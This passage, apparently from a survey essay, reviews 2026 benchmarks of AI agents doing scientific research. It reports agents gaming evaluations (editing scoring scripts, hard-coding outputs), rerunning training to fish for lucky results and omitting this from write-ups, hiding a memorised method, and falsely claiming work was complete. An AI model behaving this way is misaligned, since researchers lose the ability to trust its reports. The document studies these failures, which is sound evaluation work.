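| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 7.1% |

Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts, and got all the numbers right in another 31 that failed a blocker. If only the numbers were graded, Gemini 4 Argon would do about as well as Fable 5.1 and much better than Opus 5, but it passed fewer attempts than either. Terminal-Bench-Science grades only files, so it could not have detected this difference.

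The second column depends on the judging agent, which You and colleagues tested in two ways. The agent gave the physicists' own papers and manuscripts an average of 96.2%. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded attempts from an earlier round, it agreed with the original verdicts on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's attempts but graded other Claude models more leniently.

Physicists also read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts from that round and found nine that were wrongly marked as failures. Correcting them raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. The team then repaired the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts, so the table reflects those repairs. Nobody has read the other models' attempts as closely, and some of them may also be wrongly marked as failures.

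### Whether paying more helps

Pass rates on FrontierPhysics generally rose with the cost of an attempt, but three Claude models showed the opposite pattern. Opus 5.5 was the cheapest of the three and passed most often, Fable 5.1 came second on both counts, and Opus 5 cost the most and passed least often. The order was the same on Terminal-Bench-Science.

Raising the effort setting from second-highest to highest increased pass rates modestly. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 19.6% of attempts to 23.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 4.2% to 7.1%, though both gains could be due to chance. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra passed roughly three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out eight weeks earlier.

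### How much of the rise is real

Part of the jump on Terminal-Bench-Science may come from how the makers chose the tasks. They aimed for leading models to solve only 10–20% of them at release, and rejected tasks that the best agents of the time solved easily. They calibrated this first release against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose two equally capable agents each solve 60 of 100 proposed tasks, including 45 that both solve. If reviewers discard every task that the first agent solves, 40 remain. The first agent scores zero on them, while the second solves 15, or 38%. The second agent appears far better only because the reviewers used the first one to choose the tasks.

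The improvement also appears on FrontierPhysics, where the newer models passed about three times as often as their predecessors, with Opus 5.5 at 27.4% against 9.5% for Opus 5. Its main failure analysis used GPT-6 Astra, so the tasks are unlikely to be unusually hard for the July models in particular. It also came out after GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which makes memorised answers less likely. Most of the improvement is therefore probably real.

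Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. These results support their argument. Agents exceeded Opus 5's August score of 30% within weeks, and the 27.4% on FrontierPhysics may be surpassed just as quickly.

High scores on checkable tasks can still overstate how usable an agent's work is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of model ability, but none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

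### Checks that repeat the mistake

The physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts also recorded why it failed, sometimes giving several reasons for one attempt. They found a lack of rigour in 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27%, and missed or misread instructions in 26%. Wrong calculations and gaps in physics knowledge were less common.

One typical lapse in rigour was a check that relied on the assumption it was supposed to test. In the Rydberg task, for example, an agent could assume perfect blocking and simulate the row with two different programs, which would agree because both contained the same error. The agent would have checked its work, but r in the recovery formula from the section on EXP-Bench would still be zero. An isolated test rarely exposes this fault, because its makers supply the assumptions and do the checking.

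Other failures can appear in short tasks. GPT-6 Astra sometimes overlooked unusual cases that its method should have covered, and the hidden tests in SWE-bench Science catch this kind of mistake in a single repair.

Some of the instruction failures are debatable. The Rydberg brief mentions that neighbouring atoms block each other. The physicist expected the agent to infer that it should simplify its model or discard certain measurements, but GPT-6 Astra did not. Auditors of SciCode treated unstated expectations as defects. In FrontierPhysics they are partly deliberate, because supervisors also leave things unsaid, although a student can ask the supervisor what a remark meant.

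### Claims of completion

*FrontierChallenge* requires agents to submit several files that agree with one another. Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) released 97 of its tasks, mostly in chemistry, materials and molecular simulation. In one task, the agent receives a photograph of a thin-layer chromatography plate. The compounds in a reaction mixture have travelled different distances along the plate and left dark spots. The agent must identify the spots, reconstruct the progress of the reaction and decide when to stop it. The start and finish lines are deliberately tilted, so the agent has to measure each lane separately. It must submit a script, five tables, an annotated image, a plot for each lane and a report.

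GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code tied for first place. They averaged more than 85 points out of 100 but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The tasks are hard to complete mainly because they have so many requirements. Long working times do not explain the low completion rate, because half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts took less than eight minutes.

The grader may also be too strict. Where a criterion needs judgement, a model judge scores it three times and the scores are averaged. A pass requires at least 99.9 points, so an agent that loses a five-point criterion in just one reading scores 98.3 and fails. In electrochemistry, the best average was 94.9, yet no agent completed any of the six tasks. Nobody appears to have audited the grader, so it is unclear whether every agent missed something in each task or the grader has faults like those that held SciCode scores near 60%.

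Su and colleagues also examined the agents' final messages in 970 attempts in Claude Code. Of the 849 that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with language suggesting that the work was complete. So did 90.1% of the successful attempts, or about 109 out of 121. A scientist would learn almost nothing from the agent's announcement that it was done, because only about 15% of the attempts that sounded finished had passed, compared with 12% of all attempts.

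These messages may be honest, since an agent that has produced every file and made one small error may have no reason to think it failed. But even among attempts that scored below 50 points, 61.2% ended with such a message.

Agents showed a related weakness on SciWorkBench, whose catalyst task appeared in the first section. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 98 tasks, and the best averaged 57.38 points out of 100. Agents often checked that their code ran and that the files existed, but not whether the result fitted the scientific evidence, so they seldom reconsidered earlier choices.

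Zhang and colleagues also report that agents often knew the relevant science but applied a procedure that did not suit the data. A knowledge test like GPQA would not reveal this problem. Agents also had trouble combining evidence from text, numbers and images, so misreading a picture could spoil a later calculation.

### Work at the laboratory bench

All of these tasks take place on a computer. In the melanoma task, people had already collected, stained and scanned the tissue, and the apparatus in the Rydberg task is a simulation.

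OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test whether agents can interpret evidence from everyday laboratory work, including blurred images and failed experiments. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew the 100 tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The agent receives material such as photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings, and must judge what it shows and whether it supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its mistakes were elementary. In one task, it distinguished two patterns of DNA bands but matched them to the wrong samples, and so chose the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about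 12% too high.

BioBasicsBench tests only how agents read results. Another benchmark, AI Scientists' Last Exam, connected seven models to automated laboratories, where they chose experiments, received the measurements and decided what to try next. In one group of tasks, the models had to mix liquids to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met the strict standard. DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimisation tasks in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment.

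In some runs, the equipment began dispensing the wrong volumes without warning. In one of these runs, Claude retested an earlier recipe, got a clearly different result, and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and did not get back on target until the last round.

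## REE and Epoch AI's invention test: improving a method against a score

The models that mixed liquids in AI Scientists' Last Exam could measure after each round how close they were to the target colour. Several tests from 2026 give agents the same kind of feedback on computational problems. An agent gets a working method and a score for it, then has hours to improve the score by running its own experiments. An agent can beat a published result in these tests, whereas in PaperBenchX it can at best match one.

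### REE and its scale

In November, *REE* (Xuan, 2026) introduced the Research Entrance Exam (REE), a set of 100 open-ended problems from 23 scientific domains. The problems come from active research, and domain experts reviewed each one. The agent starts from a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Hidden tests then evaluate the final version, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). REE places the result and an established expert solution on a common scale.

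The problems need a common scale because one might measure prediction error and another running time. A simple version, which may differ from REE's own formula, gives the starter solution 0 and the expert solution 1. If s is the starter's result, e the expert's and a the agent's, the score is

(a − s) / (e − s).

Suppose the starter program predicts a property of molecules with an average error of 0.50, and the expert's program has an error of 0.30. An agent that reaches 0.35 scores 0.75, because it has closed three quarters of the gap between the two programs. An agent that reaches 0.26 scores 1.2 and has beaten the expert's program. In another problem, the starter program might take 200 seconds to run and the expert's program 100. An agent that cuts the time to 80 seconds also scores 1.2.

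An average on this scale can mislead because a few very high scores can dominate it. If the starter's error had been 0.31, for example, the agent that reached 0.26 would have scored 5. Counting the problems where the agent beats the expert solution avoids this, but a tiny improvement then counts as much as a large one.

By that count, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solutions on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both models beat expert solutions in all five of the benchmark's broad scientific areas. On average, they overtook the expert solution within two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted established methods to the problem or combined several of them.

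A lot of useful research works this way. The extra training on heterobifunctionals that improved the Novartis models in the first section was also an established technique. But the 86% doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 would beat the experts. They may have stopped improving a solution once it was good enough, and might also raise its score a lot with another 12 hours of work.

REE gives the agent the problem, a first solution and the measure of success. The agent decides which experiments to run and when to abandon an idea, decisions that SciCode and ScienceAgentBench barely test.

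### What the agents changed

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about where such gains come from. Its test, Agent4Sci, uses 20 published benchmarks that scientists in fields from genomics to cosmology use to compare machine-learning models. The team reproduced the best published result on each benchmark, then gave each of four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) 12 hours and eight graphics processors to beat it.

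On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents succeeded. The smallest gains, between 1% and 2%, could be luck, since each is the best of four agents' results. Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, but more than half of that came from two benchmarks.

One of the two benchmarks, PFDelta, tests predictions of how power flows through an electricity grid. The power entering each point of the grid should equal the power leaving it, and the benchmark measures how far a model's predictions break this rule. Opus 4.6 added a version of that measure to the quantity the model minimises during training, and adjusted some training settings. On the other benchmark, which uses images of Mars, it replaced the program that detects cone-shaped landforms with another standard one, which raised the detection score from 16.5 to 30.4.

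These were sensible engineering choices, and neither required new science. The agents mostly tuned settings or changed the type and size of the model, and rarely made changes based on the scientific problem itself. The PFDelta gain also shows how much it helps to know the scoring measure in advance, because an agent can then train a model directly on it.

An agent can also raise a score without improving anything. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the scientists' original code and data for 12 tasks, and found that the agents severely gamed the evaluation in five. Their tricks included reporting results for only a favourable part of the test set, altering the scoring script, and writing the final outputs directly into the program.

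In the main experiment, the team withheld the test data from the agents and used separate agents to run the finished models and check for cheating. The checks flagged no runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the default auditor, even for its own runs, but the team re-audited half of the runs with help from other companies' models, and the verdicts agreed.

### Epoch AI's invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that requires a new method. Epoch AI chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique of their own to improve post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text.

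GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or 100 graphics processors for 30 hours, and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the training, analyse the results and decide when to stop. Epoch AI measured how much their techniques improved on a strong existing method, as a share of SDPO's improvement on the same method. For example, if the existing method scored 60 and SDPO scored 80, a technique that scored 63 would get 15%.

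Epoch AI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with 15% of the human gain. The model's method made training much slower, so Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. A generous assessment would give the model 35%. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique essentially failed, with 2% of the human gain according to the full report (Owen, 2026).

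Both models reported better results than this, but they repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Suppose a change has no effect, so the average score stays at 60, and single runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will typically score about 62. On the invented scale above, an agent could then report about a tenth of SDPO's gain without improving anything.

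A lucky run can produce a model that really is slightly better, so it might score higher even on a hidden test. But because the improvement came from chance, the technique would do no better the next time someone used it.

The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also made the techniques sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether the models were cheating deliberately or were confused. Either way, a researcher relying on the write-ups would have believed both models had succeeded.

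### Newer models that knew the method

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't acknowledge this, although it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

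These scores can't show whether models got better at inventing methods between the summer and the autumn. The newer models are more capable in general, but their training data also included the answer, and either difference could have raised their scores. Owen and Bye think GPT-6 Astra's score came mostly from memory. Any repeat of the test will have the same problem unless it uses a human method published too recently to be in the models' training data.

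The newer models' results show that having the idea was not enough to carry it out successfully. Neither model matched SDPO, although both showed signs of having memorised it. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short. That comparison is cleaner because the model stayed the same and only the information it had changed.

SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it is a published success and many human attempts to find a better training method presumably fail. A single invention is also weak evidence about any model. *ResearchGym* applies a similar design to five papers, keeping each one's data and baselines but removing its method. It reports that a GPT-5 agent was capable of much more than it did reliably, so a second attempt at Epoch AI's test might have gone quite differently.

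### FrontierML

The agents in REE and Epoch AI's test are told which number to improve, whereas agents in FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, have to work out how to measure progress themselves.

An agent can improve the score it tracks and still do worse on a hidden test. Suppose an agent has to improve the model in the liver-toxicity project from the first section, and it decides to track the share of molecules the model misclassifies. The agent's test set has 900 glues and 100 heterobifunctionals. At first the model gets 36 glues and 14 heterobifunctionals wrong, which is 5% overall. After a change, it gets 18 glues and 25 heterobifunctionals wrong, or 4.3%. The agent keeps the change because the overall error rate has fallen, but the error rate for heterobifunctionals has risen from 14% to 25%. If the hidden test gives both types equal weight, the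 average error rate has risen from 9% to 13.5%.

An agent given the equal-weight measure at the start would reject the change immediately, but one that has to choose a measure needs to know what the model is for and which failures would matter.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine-learning challenges, including pre-training a language model without backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a neural network. The agent has 12 hours in a virtual laboratory with graphics processors, scientific papers and datasets. It runs experiments and judges how much to trust its own measurements. A hidden evaluation then scores the model or method it developed.

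Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the five models, with an average score of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None reached the benchmark's "high-performance" level on any challenge. Radar Digital doesn't explain where that level lies or how the scores are normalised, so the 0.523 can't be compared with REE's 86%. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the challenges with complete records of the agents' work, which would let others check whether the agents failed because they chose poor measures or for other reasons.

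FrontierML still sets the problem and ends in a score, unlike research that only other scientists can judge.

### Why the outcomes differ

| Test | Models | Measure of progress | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REE | Claude Opus 5.5 | Supplied | Established expert solution | Better on 86% of problems |
| Agent4Sci | Claude Opus 4.6 and three others | Supplied | Best published result | At least one agent better on all 20 benchmarks |
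| Epoch AI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Supplied | Recent human invention | 15% of the human gain |
| FrontierML | Claude Fable 5.2 | Agent must devise it | High-performance level | Not reached on any of 25 challenges |

The models' ages may affect how well they do on each test, but age can't explain the whole pattern. Opus 5.5 came out more than three months after Fable 5 and solved about three times as many tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science. But the models in Agent4Sci are older than those in Epoch AI's main test, and they still beat published results. Opus 5.5 was also tested in both REE and FrontierML, and it fell short of the top level on every FrontierML challenge.

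Another test of Fable 5 supports this. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong forum post, three models tried to shorten the time a neural network takes to learn to classify small images with 94% accuracy. Fable 5 beat the existing record, partly by using a known technique, training on smaller images first. So Fable 5, which got almost nowhere in Epoch AI's test, could improve a training method when it had a clear target and an existing technique was enough.

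Having a score to improve is probably part of the explanation, but Epoch AI's agents had one too. A score may help less when each experiment is slow and noisy. An image-classification run takes seconds, so an agent can test a small change many times to see whether it helps. Post-training a language model takes far longer, and random variation can hide a small gain or make it look like there was one.

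FrontierML's results fit the idea that agents depend on someone else to choose the measure, but they don't establish it, because the challenges may also be harder and the standard higher. None of these tests gave the same agent the same challenge both with and without the final measure, which would test the idea directly.

There is better evidence that known methods were enough for REE and Agent4Sci, because the researchers examined what the agents had changed. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gained very little from known methods, perhaps because the starting method was already strong. Fable 5 also fell short when it had the SDPO paper, so lacking a new idea may not be the only reason the agents failed. The results don't show how much of the gap came from missing ideas and how much from poor execution.

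Some of the trouble may come from working habits that a better harness could change. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents short guides to finding ideas and managing experiments, along with scheduled checklists. Opus 4.6's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. The agents also tried more varied changes that suited the scientific problem. But they were still told which score to improve, so it is unclear whether such guides would help them invent a method like SDPO or choose a sound measure themselves.

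## Shadow evaluations and Into the Unknown: new papers judged by scientists

The tests described so far all had a known way to recognise a good answer. A new research question may have no published result to match and no agreed metric to improve, so a grader has to read the paper and decide whether the agent ran the right experiments and whether its conclusion follows from them. Scientists usually rely on peer review for this, in which a conference or journal asks a few researchers to recommend accepting or rejecting each paper.

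### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist, whose 2024 version helped prompt ScienceAgentBench, has been tested this way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes a later version that starts from a broad theme, proposes ideas and discards those too close to existing papers. It then writes code and tries many variants of an experiment, carrying the best one from each stage to the next, before writing a paper and reviewing it.

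The team submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Its theme was the limitations of deep learning, which suited the paper's negative result. People did not edit the papers, but the team kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three partly by checking that the code ran and did what the idea described. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the original report of the test, mentions inaccurate citations that did not prevent acceptance.

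Another system, Zochi, did better. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted one of Zochi's papers for its main proceedings (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Even at a selective conference, acceptance is weak evidence about a single paper. NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Reviewers have a few hours and do not have to check every line. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one in. (The AI Scientist's team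 disclosed all three of its submissions and tried no other venue.)

Yamada and colleagues expect quality to rise because their automated reviewer gives higher scores to papers written with newer models. On 2025 submissions, this reviewer matched the conference's decisions about as well as one human committee matches another. But it was rather lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for a second human committee. Its rising scores therefore may not mean that the papers are getting better.

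### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues propose an alternative called a *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if reviewing for a conference. The agent can't remember the answer or look it up, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled through changes to its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about how to build an alarm that warns, without access to the correct answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Such an alarm would have been useful in the liver-toxicity project, but it is hard to build because many changes in the data don't reduce the model's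 accuracy, and users soon ignore an alarm that reacts to all of them.

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for GPUs, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and one worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. People stepped in only to patch a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and ask for more readable drafts. This went better than the team had expected, as nine of the 11 coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

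The graders nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both graders did find some merit in the work. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, was also interested to learn that a model could pick up the style of harmful answers without behaving harmfully.

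### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the logs and reviews. The first is poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat existing methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "proof by example". In Nguyen's experience, the signals it tried don't work, so the agent's test results were probably right, but a few failures can't rule out every other signal.

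Agents also responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, it criticized the personality agent for hand-picking traits that made its task easy, and Africa also objected to the choice of traits.

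The agents gave up their most ambitious aims early and rarely returned to them. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours because it gave some positive results. The alarm agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then spent most of its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. Each agent started with its boldest idea and dropped ideas after small tests, so it ended up with one of its least interesting ones. The set-up may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

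Both agents managed their resources badly. They spent less than half of their budget for model calls, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. One agent never used its paid review.

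A fault in OpenClaw may have contributed to this last failure. It forced the alarm agent's session to restart 14 times and the other agent's five times, and each restart erased the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the two agents failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of restarts.

Repeating the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gave similar results. The experiments were again too small, and the paper contributed nothing new. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first run by finding real data that had changed over time or between settings, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

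The team found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

### Conditions written in advance

There were only two papers because grading at this depth takes an expert days. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases by having scientists write down, before any agent starts, the conditions a good paper must meet.

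Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Claude Opus 5 drafted detailed instructions and rubrics from the proposals, and the scientists made 112 edits.

One task uses a program that predicts the energy of a piece of metal from the positions of its atoms. The agent must invent a better way to describe each atom's surroundings. The main target is to match an older method's accuracy with at most half of the training data, first for tantalum and then for molybdenum, niobium and rhenium. About half of the 15 tasks have no numerical target. In these, the agent must answer a question, such as where a theory stops making correct predictions, and decide which experiment would settle it.

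The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and every condition the grader will apply. It has no time limit, and the harness restarts it up to five times if it stops before finishing. The judge, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, grades each submission four times, and the majority verdict counts. The conditions cover integrity (whether the work is reported truthfully in the paper), completeness (whether the required files and records are there) and the scientist's standard for the research itself. A valid paper has to meet all of them.

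Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none was valid. The table shows how many papers passed the integrity check and the average share of conditions met. The last column combines completeness with the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.77% | 83.62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.73% | 74.89% |
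| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.38% | 80.00% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.50% | 71.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.26% | 60.15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 64.65% | 51.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.50% | 66.83% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57.36% | 52.86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54.41% | 44.25% |

Some of the failures are about paperwork. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. If a paper needed to meet only 90% of the conditions in the scientist's standard, GPT-6 Astra would have met the standard on four tasks, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three each, and Fable 5 on two.

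The targets may also be out of reach. By design, nobody had done this research before, so nobody knows whether, for example, half the data is enough for all four metals. An agent that honestly reported missing an impossible target would fail. Lee and colleagues describe what appears to be an attempt at the metals task in which GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly tried to improve its method, but the method missed the data target and did worse on all three other metals. The agent then wrote up those results. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, though it might have been the right time to stop.

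To test the judge, Lee and colleagues had the scientists read anonymised papers by three of the agents. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. On scientific quality and impact, its rubric covered about three quarters of their criticisms, and it agreed with about 64% of those. These figures count only the faults that scientists raised, so they don't measure how often the judge found faults that weren't there.

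### What the integrity check tests

The last of the five questions in the first section was whether the agent's account of its work is true. Most of the benchmarks so far don't score this, but Into the Unknown tests it directly. The judge compares the paper with the code and logs to check that each main number comes from a recorded run, that the code does what the paper describes, that the agent ran everything it claims to have run, and that it kept test data out of development. Each paper has about 18 such conditions and fails if it doesn't meet all of them.

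Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. 90 of them did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Only two presented typed-in results as if a program had computed them.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings each. The launch script included these families at only one setting, so four planned runs never started. Fable 5 then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program therefore missed the omission and reported "41/41" runs complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in later reviews. In the Rydberg task, too, a check could repeat the mistake it was meant to catch. All 15 of Fable 5's papers failed the integrity check.

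Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent noticed it had missed a requirement and documented the gap without fixing it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations added caveats. In 21, it replaced the required work with something smaller or easier.

Opus 4.8 could write honest papers for Kirgis and colleagues and still fail this check every time because the two teams were looking for different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for results misrepresented to support a more attractive conclusion. In Into the Unknown, a paper fails if, for example, it mentions 400 rounds of training and the logs show 320. An agent can make that mistake without intending to deceive.

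### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined what these failures consist of. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each in the agent's files. Excluding numbers that were only settings, 158 came from the right result and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear at all.

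One paper, for example, reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but in the files that value belonged to the baseline the method was meant to beat. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents seldom invent numbers and mostly attach real ones to the wrong experiment. If so, the problem is closer to bad record-keeping than to the made-up data that sometimes appeared in BixBench3 or the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's invention test.

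The count of 47 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value matches something. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers, about 88% still had a match, so an invented number usually would too. One paper's "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence. Cases like the fidelity are better evidence, because the match is the same quantity for a different method.

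For the same reason, a program can't verify a paper just by searching the files for its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the matching value in the files. The score is

shared words / √(words around the number × distinct words in both).

If a sentence has eight relevant words and a label has five, and they share three, there are ten distinct words and the score is 3/√80, or 0.34. The program certifies the number only if it scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than every decoy. The program makes up to ten decoys by slightly shifting the number's last digits.

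The program certified 85 numbers, and human readers traced 78 of them to the right result. But in papers not used to develop it, an estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a mistake. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes another system, ReAgent, which compares a paper's claims with its code and then runs the code to see whether the results support the claims. Checks like these need complete records, and Ding and colleagues found that the makers of research agents often don't release them.

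Alfaqeeh and colleagues also regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the count of 114 failures depends partly on the judge. GPT-6 Astra had also graded its own work and another OpenAI model's. But Opus 5.5 also found the fewest integrity faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their lead.

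### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample, and the people who graded them were hardly neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study. Africa added a private remark to the review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which shows the kind of preference that could bias a grader. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

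Some of the criticisms don't depend on personal preference, though. Anyone can count the pages or see that the personality paper had no charts of its results. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same faults, and they had no rival method to defend. But they had no good paper to accept, so we can't tell whether they are discerning judges either. Into the Unknown found similar behaviour in many more attempts, with different graders. It can't confirm that agents lack judgement in choosing a direction, because scientists had already chosen one for them.

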